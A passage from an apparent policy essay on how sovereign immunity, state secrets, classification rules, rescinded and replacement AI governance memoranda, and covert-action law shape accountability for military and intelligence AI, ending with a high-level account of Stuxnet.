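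The Supreme Court rejected that approach in April 2026, in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp. et al* (2026). Ahmad Nayeb, a Taliban operative working for a Fluor Corporation subcontractor at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan, built a bomb on the base and killed five people with it in 2016. The Army had cleared him for work despite knowing of past Taliban involvement, but its investigators mainly blamed Fluor, which had let him check out tools he did not need and walk around unescorted for nearly an hour. Winston Hencely, a soldier who confronted the bomber and was permanently disabled, could not sue the Army, so he sued Fluor. Six of the nine justices let the suit continue because the military had neither ordered nor authorised the conduct Hencely complained of. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor Operating in a Combat* (2026) concludes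 that the ruling also displaces the tests used by the appeals courts in Washington and Philadelphia.

The case involved no AI, but the majority's account of *Boyle* matters to AI companies. The justices wrote that contractors would generally have no protection when the government bought a "stock model" or when its specifications did not address the alleged defect. They repeated an example from *Boyle* in which the government orders an air conditioner and specifies only its cooling capacity. The manufacturer must still include the safety features that state law requires.

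Most military AI is more like the air conditioner than the helicopter hatch, because the Pentagon asks for a result, such as software that finds vehicles in drone footage, and nobody specifies how a neural network should tell a truck from a missile launcher. A chatbot that its maker also sells to the public is close to a stock product. It is uncertain how judges will treat a trained model, but a supplier might have a stronger defense if the Army had measured and approved a particular error rate. The supplier would also have to show that it had disclosed the dangers it knew of, which gives companies a reason to tell the Pentagon about their models' faults.

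The government's immunity can increase what a contractor has to pay. Justice Samuel Alito noted in dissent that Fluor might have to pay all of Hencely's compensatory damages under South Carolina law, even if the Army was partly to blame, because Hencely cannot recover anything from the Army. An AI supplier could likewise be the only defendant worth suing, as DuPont was after Vitek went bankrupt.

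Contractors also have a defence, from the 1940 case *Yearsley*, for work that the government validly authorised and directed. In February 2026 the Supreme Court unanimously held that this is a defence to liability, not an immunity from suit (Manfredi, 2026, *Supreme Court Holds That Denials Of Contractor “Immunity” Are Not Immediately Appealable*). A contractor that loses this argument early must therefore go through the trial before it can appeal, which makes such suits more expensive to fight.

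Congress could reverse much of this. It has already protected contractors who test atomic weapons. The Pentagon can also agree to indemnify suppliers against unusually hazardous risks, in which case taxpayers would bear the cost.

### Secrets and political questions

Even a claim that fits no exception can fail because the evidence is secret. Under the state secrets privilege, the head of a department formally claims that disclosure would endanger national security, and a judge decides whether there is a reasonable danger of that, preferably without examining the material. The privilege excludes the evidence, and the suit ends if the parties cannot argue it fairly without it. *The State Secrets Sidestep* distinguishes this privilege from a much narrower rule, which dates from a dispute over a Civil War spy's pay and bars all suits about secret contracts. It argues that the executive branch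 has tried, with some success, to blur the distinction.

The modern state secrets privilege comes from *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). An Air Force bomber had crashed in Georgia during a test of secret equipment, and the widows of civilians killed in the crash sued. The Supreme Court let the Air Force withhold its accident report. In 2000 the daughter of one of the dead men found the report, which had been declassified. It described maintenance failures and contained little about the equipment. An appeals court refused in 2005 to reopen the case, reasoning that officials might honestly have thought that details about the bomber would help an enemy. Even if officials did think so, withholding the report hid evidence of negligence for almost half a century.

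The privilege can also cover facts that the public already knows. Abu Zubaydah, whom the CIA tortured at a secret prison, wanted two former CIA contractors to testify for a criminal investigation in Poland. The European Court of Human Rights had already found that the prison was in Poland, as NAAG's *Supreme Court Report* explains. The US Supreme Court upheld the privilege in 2022 and ordered his request dismissed, because the contractors' testimony could amount to official confirmation of the prison's location. A lawsuit over a classified targeting program might likewise fail even if journalists had already reported on the program.

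Courts also dismiss cases under the political question doctrine, because the Constitution leaves some decisions to Congress and the president. In 1998 American missiles destroyed a Sudanese pharmaceutical plant that officials had linked to Osama bin Laden. The owners said the plant made medicine and the attack was a mistake. Griffith (2010), writing for the appeals court in Washington, held that judges could not decide whether the attack was justified. Judges can still rule on purely legal questions, such as whether the government had the authority to act.

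The same court applied that precedent when relatives of two Yemeni men sued over a 2012 drone strike. The relatives asked only for a declaration that the strike was unlawful, but the judges dismissed the case without deciding whether the allegations were true. In *The DC Circuit Refuses to Adjudicate TVPA Claim Regarding the Lawfulness of*, the lawyer Loeb (2017) accepted that the ruling followed precedent but argued that the court had improperly refused to decide a claim under a statute on torture and extrajudicial killing. The Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal.

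Judge Janice Rogers Brown wrote the decision and also a separate opinion criticising the doctrine behind it. In *Ahmed Salem Bin Ali Jaber v. United States*, Brown (2017) argued that a rule designed for a single retaliatory strike was "wholly inadequate" for a standard procedure that the government would repeat hundreds or thousands of times. The criticism applies even more strongly to targeting software. A court that reviewed the software's error rate, as it might review a factory's, would be examining a routine process rather than a president's decision to respond to an attack. But American judges have not drawn that distinction, and Brown felt bound by precedent.

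### Three deaths from one fault

Suppose the US Army buys a drone that selects and attacks its own targets. The drone's recognition software, which a company adapted from a commercial product, sometimes mistakes hand tools for rifles. Because of this fault, the drone kills an American soldier on duty at a base abroad, a foreign civilian in a village near the fighting, and a hiker beside a test range in Arizona.

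| Victim | Suing the United States | Suing the supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Soldier abroad | Stops at *Feres* | Could go ahead if the Army did not specify or approve the faulty feature |
| Foreign civilian | Stops at the foreign country exception, with the combatant activities exception behind it | Probably stops if the complaint is about the decision to attack; unclear if it is about the defect |
| Hiker in Arizona | Could go ahead if staff broke a specific rule or made an ordinary slip; otherwise probably stops at the discretionary function exception | Could go ahead, as for the soldier |

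The hiker's family has the best case against the government. An operator who carelessly loads the wrong map makes no policy judgment, so the discretionary function exception should not apply. If the family instead challenges the decision to test the drone so close to a public trail, the government will answer that it was weighing safety against military need. The family might also need classified test results, which the government could try to withhold as it withheld evidence in *Reynolds*, a case that also arose from a crash inside the United States.

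The soldier's family would depend on *Hencely*. The supplier would probably blame the Army for using the drone in unsuitable conditions, and the family would need military records and witnesses to answer that. Alito warned in his dissent of this sort of trial, in which the parties question commanders about wartime decisions.

Leaving out any demand for money would not help the foreign civilian's family, since the Yemeni relatives tried that and their suit still failed. Suing in their own country would not help either, because courts generally grant foreign states immunity for the acts of their armed forces.

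The foreign civilian's case has a real precedent. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes*, which carried the Aegis system for tracking and engaging aircraft, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. Relatives sued the United States and the companies that had built Aegis. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed the claims against both under the combatant activities exception, although Congress had never declared war. The Navy's investigators found that the crew had misread accurate data, so the companies might have won at trial anyway. But the judges rejected the claims against the companies without asking whether the Navy had chosen the alleged defects, and that part of the ruling is difficult to reconcile with *Hencely*.

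### The United Kingdom

Britain opened its government to tort suits in 1947, a year after the United States, and also kept a ban on claims by service members. Parliament suspended that ban in 1987. The remaining barrier is combat immunity, a judge-made rule that soldiers owe no duty of care during active operations against an enemy.

In *Smith v Ministry of Defence* (2013), the UK Supreme Court considered claims from the Iraq war. Families of soldiers killed in lightly armoured Snatch Land Rovers argued that the ministry should have provided better vehicles. Other claimants argued that poor training and a lack of equipment for identifying friendly vehicles led one British Challenger tank to fire on another. The court let the claims continue by four votes to three, holding that combat immunity does not cover decisions about equipment and training made far from the battlefield. The majority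 also warned trial judges not to impose unrealistic duties on armed forces. The dissenters feared that courts would end up judging how the country buys its weapons.

A British soldier's family could therefore argue that the ministry had bought badly tested recognition software, while *Feres* bars an American family from making that argument. But the tank claimants complained that the ministry had fielded identification technology too slowly, so liability to soldiers could push an army towards AI that prevents friendly fire as well as away from AI that causes it, just as malpractice suits increased doctors' demand for safer devices.

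Foreign victims have had some success suing in Britain, mainly when British forces held them in custody. In 2017 the High Court awarded damages to four Iraqis whom British forces had unlawfully detained or mistreated. Claims over deaths from air strikes are much weaker, since the European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2001 that the victims of a NATO bombing in Belgrade fell outside its protection. A 2021 law also bars most injury and death claims from overseas operations after six years.

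Israel's courts are more willing than American ones to review the use of force. Brown cites a decision in which Israel's Supreme Court held that terrorists are civilians whom the state may attack only while they directly participate in hostilities. But Israeli law exempts the state from paying damages for many wartime acts.

### What immunity leaves in place

Immunity from civil suits does not protect anyone from prosecution. An American soldier who recklessly launched a weapon could face a court martial for manslaughter or dereliction of duty. International law also holds commanders criminally responsible if they knew, or should have known, that their subordinates were committing war crimes and failed to act. That rule is hard to apply to AI, because a machine is not a subordinate who can commit a crime. Prosecutors would more likely have to prove that the commander used the system recklessly,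 which is difficult if the commander relied on an official test report.

States also pay victims voluntarily. The Army's claims rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations, lift the bar on claims from foreign countries for several kinds of claim but keep the bar on combat claims. An Afghan farmer could therefore seek payment more easily if an Army truck knocked down his wall than if an Army missile destroyed his house. For combat losses the Pentagon can make condolence payments, and in 2019 Congress authorised up to $3 million a year for them. These payments help families, but the Pentagon decides whether to make them and admits no fault. The relatives in the Yemeni case say that an official offered them $100,000 after the strike, said the money came from the United States, and withdrew that statement when they asked for it in writing.

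Under international law, a state must make reparation for unlawful acts by its forces and cannot avoid this by blaming a machine. The 1907 Hague Convention on land warfare makes states liable for all their soldiers' violations of its rules. But the claim usually belongs to the victim's government, which may be weak or may have agreed to the strike. International courts can also hear the case only if both states have consented. Iran took the airliner case to the International Court of Justice, and in 1996 the United States settled, agreeing to pay the families $61.8 million without admitting liability.

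### Has immunity affected a decision to adopt?

None of these cases contains evidence that an official chose an autonomous system, or rushed one into service, because nobody could sue. This absence is only weak evidence against the claim. Judges dismiss these suits before the victims can demand internal documents, so evidence of such a motive would rarely come out in court.

Lawyers and judges often assert that liability changes behaviour. One reason for the discretionary function exception, according to Contino and Kuersten, is the worry that officials who fear damages will neglect good policy. Alito argued that the prospect of lawsuits could undermine the use of contractors near combat. Five days after *Hencely*, Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) reported that defence contractors were likely to reconsider risk and pricing. These are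 predictions, and the last two are about contractors rather than armies.

The closest thing to evidence is in Brown's separate opinion. Brown points out that killing suspects with drones avoids the trials, appeals and petitions for release that follow capture, and quotes a commentator who thought the Obama administration had in effect adopted a policy of killing instead of capturing. American courts review long detentions but will not review the decision to launch a missile, which may have steered officials towards drone strikes. But Brown also lists other attractions, including low cost, close surveillance and no danger to American crews, and any of these could explain the choice. The example is also about remote killing rather than autonomy, because human pilots flew those drones.

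Sovereign immunity cannot explain why one American military service adopts AI before another, because it protects them all in nearly the same way. Comparing the British and American armies would be more useful. If soldiers' lawsuits matter, British testing should have become more careful since 2013 for equipment that endangers Britain's own troops, but not for weapons that endanger only foreigners. The two armies differ so much in money and ambition that only changes over time within each would be good evidence.

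*Hencely* may allow a better test, though it would test the effect of contractors' liability, not of the state's immunity. The decision increased the legal risk for companies that run systems in war zones but left the Army's immunity unchanged. Companies that build equipment to the Army's precise specifications kept their defence under *Boyle*. If liability affects adoption, we should now see companies that operate AI alongside troops raise their prices, ask for indemnities or withdraw, while companies that build to specification do not.

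## Classification and what it hides

Most failures never reach a court, so secrecy matters long before a judge considers the state secrets privilege. American officials classify information as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret according to how much damage they expect its disclosure to do. Access to the most sensitive programmes requires a clearance, a need for the information and a place on the programme's own access list, so a colonel with a Top Secret clearance may know nothing about the targeting programme in the next building.

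A 2009 executive order forbids officials to classify information to conceal lawbreaking, inefficiency or mistakes, or to prevent embarrassment. But they can have a good reason to classify the error rate of recognition software, since an enemy who knew which trucks the software misses would use those trucks. Honest officials can therefore hide a bad system without meaning to.

### One failure, step by step

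Suppose a classified programme uses AI to search drone footage for mobile missile launchers. After a software update, it starts mislabelling water tankers as launchers when the ground is wet. An analyst accepts one of these labels, a commander approves a strike, and the strike kills five people delivering water.

The analyst and the drone crew are the first people who could notice that a strike hit the wrong target. They watch the footage afterwards, but they expect to see a wrecked launcher, and burnt metal looks much the same from above. If they record a success, nobody else has a reason to review the strike.

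If someone does report a doubt, the command can open an inquiry, and investigators with the right clearances can establish that the missile hit a tanker. To find out why, they need the programme's engineers, who may work for a contractor. If the contractor adapted a commercial model, the people who understand that model best may have no clearance and so never hear of the problem. A second unit using the same model in a different secret programme may not hear of it either, because it has no official need to know about the first programme. It could repeat the mistake while the first unit is fixing it.

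If a missile kills five people by mistake, their neighbours will know about the deaths but may not know whose missile it was. Even specialists often cannot tell whether the Pentagon or the CIA carried out a particular strike. A journalist can interview survivors and buy satellite images, and this evidence might force an agency to admit the error. But it would not reveal that the agency had updated its targeting software, so the public might learn of the mistake without learning that a machine had suggested the strike.

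More people can see a civilian product fail. Researchers compared warnings from the sepsis tool Narayanan and Kapoor describe with patients' records, found that it had missed most cases, and published the result. Other hospitals could then check their own figures and demand repairs or cancel their contracts, and patients could look for a lawyer. These responses depend on someone outside the company learning that the tool had failed. In the tanker case, only people with security clearances know about the failure, and they could go to prison for telling anyone else. Companies also conceal failures, and their disclosure of AI incidents is patchy, but they cannot have a customer prosecuted for describing one.

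Military and intelligence bodies can still correct some faults internally. A commander could order a return to the old software the same afternoon, faster than any court or regulator would act, and crews who stop trusting a tool may ignore it. But these corrections depend entirely on insiders noticing the fault and wanting to report it.

### Fewer people in the decision

In *Losing public law values*, the Miller Center's extract from *The Double Black Box*, Deeks argues that secrecy makes policies worse, because fewer people help to develop them, and harder to correct, because it helps officials conceal what went wrong. Deeks's example is the Gulf of Tonkin incident of 1964, when the White House reported that North Vietnam had attacked two American destroyers, though no such attack had happened. Deeks thinks Congress would probably not have given President Johnson such open-ended authority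 to fight in Vietnam if more officials and legislators had known the truth.

AI further shrinks the group of people who can assess a classified system, because many people with clearances cannot judge the technology. Staff of the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress created, interviewed officials at several levels who freely admitted that they did not understand basic AI concepts. Senior officials may then defer to junior engineers, who decide what a system should prioritise but may know little about law or foreign policy. The groupthink that worries Deeks is more likely when few people can assess a system and officials feel pressure to approve new tools to win a race.

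Lawyers also have difficulty understanding technical systems. The office that coordinates US intelligence once misunderstood how the National Security Agency's surveillance tools worked and misdescribed them to the secret court that supervises such surveillance, even though those tools were easier to explain than a neural network.

Vendors can exploit this ignorance. Deeks cites reports that some Pentagon contractors, including firms that worked on the drone-footage programme Project Maven, sold unremarkable technology by describing it in military language. Outsiders cannot easily check these sales, because the public rarely sees the contracts and freedom of information law does not apply to contractors.

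The commission finished its work in 2021, before ChatGPT was released, so officials probably know more now. A small, poorly informed group could also reject a good tool as easily as approve a bad one. Publicity seems to help. Patel notes that Deeks found two cases in which public objections led an agency to change its AI plans.

### Exemptions from ordinary AI rules

Even without secrecy, the main rules on government and commercial AI mostly exclude national security uses. In the United States, the president's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets the rules for federal agencies. Its *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) requires agencies to manage the risks of "high-impact" AI and to stop using a system if they cannot reduce its risks properly. The rules do not cover AI in national security systems, which by law include systems for intelligence,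 military command and weapons, but not routine administration such as payroll. They therefore apply to the Pentagon's hiring software but not to its target recognition software.

Civilian agencies must also publish a list of their AI uses every year. Under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), they report whether they tested each high-impact system before using it, whether anyone independent reviewed it, and whether the people it affects can appeal. They are not allowed to leave a system off the public list to avoid embarrassment. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies do not have to submit or publish a list. The Pentagon must still publish a summary whenever it waives a safeguard for a system the rules cover, but the intelligence agencies do not have to.

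In the tanker example, a reporter or legislator might have learned from a public list that the software existed, which they need to know before they can ask about it. The list would not have revealed the fault.

The European Union (EU) drew a similar line in its AI Act. Article 2 excludes AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether the user is an army or a private company. Recital 24 bases this exclusion on the EU treaties, which leave national security to member states, and on international law, which already governs armed force. Legislators were deciding who should regulate military AI, and did not conclude that it needs less regulation.

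The word "exclusively" means that if a company sells the same face recognition software to an army and a police force, the police version has to comply. A Verfassungsblog article argues that the boundary may be hard to apply because national security overlaps with public security, which the act does cover. The EU's highest court has also ruled, in cases about telephone and internet records, that governments cannot escape EU law just by invoking national security.

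The Council of Europe's convention on AI, a human rights treaty that opened for signature in September 2024, does not cover matters of national defence. Countries also need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, although those activities must still respect international law and democratic institutions.

### The 2024 memorandum and what replaced it

On October 24, 2024, the Biden administration tried to fill the American gap by issuing the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as NSM-25. A companion document, the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), set out detailed rules for the systems that the budget office's rules left out.

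The framework prohibited some uses outright, such as removing people from actions critical to a president's decision to launch nuclear weapons. Agencies could use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike only if they had rigorously tested it and trained staff oversaw the estimates. For other high-impact uses, such as labelling someone a suspected terrorist, agencies had to write down how the system might fail, test it in realistic conditions, and avoid using it if it did not perform as intended. Where practicable, someone who had not helped develop the system had to evaluate it. Autonomous weapons remained under a separate Pentagon directive.

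The software that misidentified the tankers would probably have counted as high-impact, because its output was a principal basis for a decision that endangered people's safety. Its operators would have needed training in its known failures, and the agency would have needed a process for reporting misuse. But most of the resulting information would have stayed inside the government. Agencies sent their lists of high-impact systems to the president's national security adviser but, as Patel points out, did not have to publish them. The public was to receive a yearly count of waivers and as much of an annual oversight report as secrecy allowed.

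An agency's chief AI officer could waive any of the minimum safeguards for a year, and then renew the waiver, if the safeguard would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The same officer was responsible for promoting AI within the agency. Patel adds that the privacy and civil liberties offices, which were assigned much of the oversight, have historically lacked the access and resources to do it.

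On June 5, 2026, President Trump rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance" in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). That guidance would include the framework. Agencies were due to start following the safeguards in April 2025, so the safeguards applied for little more than a year at most. Agencies' own internal rules presumably continue until the agencies rewrite them.

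Trump gave officials 90 days, until September 3, 2026, to replace the policy on AI in national security systems, and told them to keep the new policy consistent with the civilian rules "to the extent appropriate". A classified annex was due by the same date. It is unclear whether either has been issued, and the public may never be able to read the annex.

The administration and its critics describe the change differently. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) calls NSM-25 outdated and says it burdened adoption with "ideological mandates". *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the privacy group EPIC, objects that the new memorandum supports civil liberties only in words. But Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees the memorandum as part of a turn towards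 caution after the administration's early hostility to AI regulation.

The text partly supports both readings. Trump still requires rigorous testing, holds commanders responsible for respecting civil liberties, and asked for standard test methods by early October. The specific prohibitions and the public count of waivers are gone, unless the new policy restores them. Deeks observed that only the executive branch has imposed real rules on its own national security AI, and in June 2026 the president removed many of those rules without asking Congress.

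### Why new models reach secret networks late

Secrecy also slows adoption, because agency staff may not enter classified information into an ordinary chatbot. In March 2026 ISOO, the National Archives office that oversees classification, reminded agencies that this ban covers any AI system connected to the internet or to an environment not accredited to hold such information (ISOO, 2026).

A new model needs accreditation, the formal approval of a system's security. To get it, the supplier needs computers in a secure building, on a network with no internet connection, and staff with clearances to install and maintain the model there. A Top Secret clearance can take many months. Security officials then examine how the system handles secrets and who could break into it, and one agency may not accept another's approval. Each new version also has to be moved to the isolated network, so users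 may be left with an old version whose faults the supplier has already fixed for the public.

The dates that companies have announced give some idea of the delay.

| Model | Public release | Classified network | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | May 2024, installed on Microsoft's isolated Top Secret cloud | 14 months |
| Claude 3 | March 2024 | November 2024, on Palantir's system for Secret information | 8 months |
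| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | November 2024, on the same system | 5 months |

After GPT-4 was installed, Microsoft's service still needed accreditation, which it received in January 2025, 22 months after the model's public release. The shorter delays for Claude may not reflect a trend, because Secret networks are easier to enter than Top Secret ones. Agencies could also have used a model before anyone announced it.

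The White House evidently thinks the delay is still a problem. In NSPM-11, Trump ordered agencies to close the "capability gap" between the models available to the public and those available to national security staff. GovExec's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) links the order to a growing belief in the White House that these agencies are moving too slowly. In its January 2026 strategy, the Pentagon had already set a target of fielding new models within 30 days of their public release.

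Accreditation is slow, but it mainly checks whether a system protects secrets and resists intruders, so software that cannot tell a tanker from a missile launcher could pass. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum NSPM 12* requires cybersecurity rules for national security systems to be at least as strict as those for other federal systems, but no equivalent requirement covers their AI safeguards. This difference fits the incentives in Shavell's model, since a leak hurts the agency itself, while a mistaken strike mostly hurts other people.

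Isolation also allows the use of models that outsiders cannot test. In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. These models refuse less often when working with classified material. Researchers can examine the public versions of Claude, but their findings may not apply to Claude Gov because its refusals differ.

### Using AI to decide what is secret

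The Pentagon plans to use AI in classification. On October 5, 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a small trial to begin within six months, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026). The trial will use the Automated Classification Management Environment, a set of tools that the Air Force developed. If the trial succeeds, the system will become the Pentagon's single authoritative reference for original classification decisions, the first rulings that information is secret. Specially designated officials have traditionally made those rulings.

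The case for automation is strong. Hundreds of officials make these decisions with old software, and the Air Force has acknowledged high error rates, frequent over-classification and a backlog of about 140 million paper pages. In his memo, Feinberg blames current procedures for slowing innovation by "trapping vital data in stovepipes" and for delaying the release of information to the public.

Josh Wallin, a defence researcher at the Center for a New American Security, told DefenseScoop that automation could reduce these errors but might also make new ones faster. An adversary could also piece together a secret from many releases that each look harmless.

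The trial could make the Pentagon more open or more secretive. Officials may lose their careers for releasing a real secret but seldom hear complaints about classifying too much, so their past decisions probably lean towards secrecy. Software trained on those decisions would lean the same way. If it wrongly marked a report on a failed AI system as secret, the people most likely to object would be unable to read it. The Pentagon could check for such errors by having cleared reviewers reclassify a random sample of documents by hand, and could publish the rate of over-classification without revealing their contents.

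### Whether secrecy speeds adoption

In June 2023, three months after GPT-4's public release, Microsoft began offering the model to US federal agencies, including the Pentagon, for unclassified work. It wasn't even installed for Top Secret users until 11 months later. These users had the same foreign rivals as the unclassified users and more protection from public scrutiny, yet they got the model later, which is the opposite of what the timing claim predicts.

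The comparison is imperfect because unclassified chatbots mostly draft documents and answer questions, while a model on a secret network might help choose targets. Even a fully accountable agency might have introduced the model on the secret network more slowly. GPT-4 is also a commercial product that somebody had to bring onto the isolated network. Secret agencies could be well ahead with software they build themselves, where they face fewer objections and no obligation to list what they use. The public cannot check this, because the dates are usually secret too.

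The available evidence suggests that secrecy delays agencies' use of commercial models, but its effect on the timing of tools they build themselves is unknown. Secrecy more clearly hinders correction, because it hides failures in both kinds of tool from most of the people who might demand a fix. If the Pentagon meets its 30-day target, most of the delay will disappear, but the failures will stay just as hidden. The claim that shielded agencies adopt first could then become more accurate than it was for GPT-4.

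## Covert operations and autonomous cyber tools

Classification hides what an agency does. In a covert action, the public may see the result, such as wrecked machinery at a nuclear plant, but the state responsible never admits to it. The victims can't confidently accuse anyone, and other governments have no official admission to respond to. Inside the US government, however, covert action follows stricter rules than most secret military work.

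### How a president authorises a covert action

Before 1974 a president could let the CIA act abroad and later plausibly claim not to have known. Congress ended this by forbidding the CIA to spend money on such operations unless the president personally approved them in a "finding". *The Domestic Legal Framework for US Military Cyber Operations* (Chesney, 2020) explains that a president who has to take responsibility has a selfish reason to stop foolish plans. White Houses have since developed a vetting process in which other departments, such as State, can object. This process is slower and may block some good but risky ideas.

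*Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions*, the current U.S. Code statute, requires the president to find in writing that a covert action supports identifiable foreign policy aims and is important to national security. In an emergency the president can decide first and write the finding within 48 hours, but cannot approve an action after the fact. The finding must name every agency with a significant part in the operation. It cannot authorise any action that would violate the Constitution or a US statute, but the statute does not mention international law.

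The House and Senate intelligence committees normally receive the finding before the operation begins. In extraordinary circumstances the president may tell only eight senior legislators, but must then inform the other committee members within 180 days or explain in writing why not. Agencies must also report significant failures. The committees cannot veto a finding, but Congress can refuse to fund the operation.

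The committees must receive a new notice of any significant change to an approved operation. In deciding whether a change is significant, the president must consider factors such as whether it risks lives, needs new legal authority or could seriously damage foreign relations. Autonomy is not one of the listed factors, so if the CIA replaced human hackers with AI agents, the committees would have to be told only if the president judged the change significant on other grounds.

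### How secret military hacking escaped that process

The definition of covert action applies to every agency, not only the CIA, but it excludes intelligence gathering and "traditional" military activities. When the armed forces began operating in foreign networks, government lawyers argued for years about what "traditional" meant. Some asked whether hacking resembled older military operations. Others relied on a compromise between Congress and the first President Bush, under which an operation counted as traditional if service members commanded and carried it out and either fighting was under way or top officials had approved plans for it. Peacetime hacking that the Pentagon meant to deny did not clearly pass either test.

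Congress tried to settle the question in 2011, but its wording was too vague. By 2018 legislators complained that the executive branch had "squandered years" on the argument, during which the Pentagon could propose operations outside war zones only if it would conduct them openly. That year Congress declared that any clandestine military operation in cyberspace is a traditional military activity. An operation is usually called "clandestine" if it is itself hidden and "covert" if its sponsor is hidden. But the 2018 law, *Authorities concerning military cyber operations* in the U.S. Code, defines "clandestine" to include operations that the government does not intend to acknowledge. As a result, a deniable hack by the Army is not a covert action, though it would be if the CIA carried it out.

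Congress gave the military a substitute set of rules.

| | Covert action | Secret military cyber operation |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | President, in writing | President or defence secretary, not necessarily in writing |
| Committees informed | Intelligence | Defence |
| Timing of notice | Normally before the operation starts | Within 48 hours afterwards for sensitive operations and for the use of approved cyber weapons; otherwise at a quarterly briefing |

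Under a neighbouring section of the U.S. Code, an operation outside acknowledged hostilities is "sensitive" if officials expect at least a medium risk of side effects, retaliation, discovery or lost intelligence, or if it actually causes side effects on that scale. Whether the military must give notice therefore depends partly on its own estimates. Engineers can test a program that follows fixed rules and estimate fairly well what else it might damage. This would be much harder with an AI agent that chooses its own route through a network, so an honest official could rate an operation as low-risk and be badly wrong. The duty to notify would still apply if the operation caused damage on that scale and the military found out.

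Preparation for an attack can fall outside the 48-hour rule, as Ali (2019) argued in *The Bloody Nose*. Breaking into a network to gather information is intelligence work, but the same access may later be used for sabotage. For this reason, Watford (2023), in *A New Framework for Cyber Operations*, considers the division between military activity and intelligence collection outdated. Autonomy would make the problem worse. The rules depend on a person deciding at some point to move from spying to sabotage, and on lawyers being able to examine that decision. If one program did both autonomously, lawyers would have to review everything it might do before its release.

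The 2018 law is fairly close to a test that could separate the effects of rivalry and legal protection, because the United States had the same main rivals before and after it. Cyber Command carried out bolder operations afterwards, disrupting the networks of a Russian propaganda organisation around the midterm elections that November and attacking Iranian systems in 2019 after Iran shot down an American drone. But the command had also adopted a more aggressive strategy in 2018, and that August the president delegated more authority over these operations to the defence secretary, as the law firm Wiley describes in *Navigating the New Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber Enabled Crime*. No public evidence suggests that the new operations were especially autonomous.

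In August 2026 President Trump extended some of this work to private companies. Mayer Brown's *Presidential Memorandum Authorizes Vetted Private Companies to Conduct Offensive Cyber Operations* (2026) explains that vetted American contractors will be able to spy on and attack the networks of foreign criminal groups under federal direction. They need the government's written approval before an attack. The same companies could face prosecution for breaking into a computer in the course of their ordinary business. If they use riskier tools for the government than for other clients, that would be good evidence that legal protection matters, though a classified annex may keep outsiders from finding out.

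Britain protects its spies more directly. Under the Intelligence Services Act 1994, a minister can authorise members of its foreign intelligence agencies to commit acts abroad for which they would otherwise be liable in British courts. As with an American finding, a named politician must take responsibility.

### Deniability as a reason for autonomy

A government's denial of a covert operation can collapse when its people are captured. In 1960 the United States said that an aircraft lost over the Soviet Union had been studying the weather, until the Soviets revealed that they had captured its pilot. Hackers usually work remotely, but some have to get close to their target. In 2018 the Dutch authorities caught four Russian military intelligence officers in The Hague with equipment for breaking into wireless networks in the boot of a rented car. If Russia had had software that could break in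 on its own, it would not have had to risk the officers' capture.

A communication link can also expose the sender, because investigators may trace it or watch who uses it. A tool that needs no instructions after its release leaves no such link to trace. If it also runs on a widely available AI model, its methods may reveal little about who sent it, since a criminal gang could have used the same model.

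Some of these advantages apply even when the attacker doesn't need deniability. The most sensitive networks have no connection to the internet, so the software has to be able to work alone once inside. Radio jamming in Ukraine creates a similar need for autonomy by cutting drones off from their operators.

Covertness also gives planners strong reasons to keep control. A tool that behaves unexpectedly attracts security companies, which take it apart and publish what they find. The agency then loses the tool, its access and possibly years of work, and enemies can copy the design. Exposure hurts the agency itself, as the loss of a ship does in the earlier worked example, so a covert agency should be careful about anything that might draw attention. But it has much less reason to prevent harm that nobody will notice or trace.

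### Stuxnet

In June 2010 a Belarusian security company reported finding Stuxnet, a worm (a program that copies itself from one computer to another) designed to sabotage industrial equipment. Its target was probably the plant at Natanz where Iran enriches uranium in centrifuges. In 2012 David Sanger of *The New York Times* reported that the United States and Israel had built the worm. Neither government has acknowledged doing so.

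Such plants seldom connect their control systems to the internet, so the attackers could not count on steering the worm once it was inside. Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier* (2011) explains that they put everything needed for the sabotage into the program itself. They first infected five organisations with a presence in Iran. The worm then spread through office networks and on USB sticks, which staff could carry to the isolated computers without knowing the sticks were infected.

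The worm checked each computer for a particular configuration of industrial equipment and carried out no sabotage if it did not find it. At its target, it would change the speed of the centrifuges' motors. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) describes a first attack that sped the motors up for 15 minutes and, about 27 days later, a second that slowed them down for 50 minutes. The worm hid all this from the plant's staff, and nobody had to order any of these steps.

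The software's autonomy was narrow. It only had to recognise a target that people had chosen, much as a guided missile does, and it could not choose a different one.

Stuxnet's makers built in several limits besides the check for the right equipment. A copy on a USB stick deleted itself after infecting three computers, and the makers programmed the final versions to stop spreading on June 24, 2012. They also seem to have tested the worm thoroughly. Symantec estimated that five to ten core developers might have needed six months and a replica of the target's equipment. Richard Clarke, a former White House counterterrorism official, told *Smithsonian* magazine that the limits looked like the work of government lawyers.

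The damage from Stuxnet is less certain than its reputation suggests. Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, out of a peak of 8,692. Albright and colleagues thought Stuxnet was a reasonable explanation because the speeds in its code matched that model of centrifuge. But up to 10% of these machines broke each year anyway, and the researchers could not confirm that the plant used the components the worm looked for. Output of enriched uranium rose over the same months, though it stayed well below what the centrifuges should have produced.

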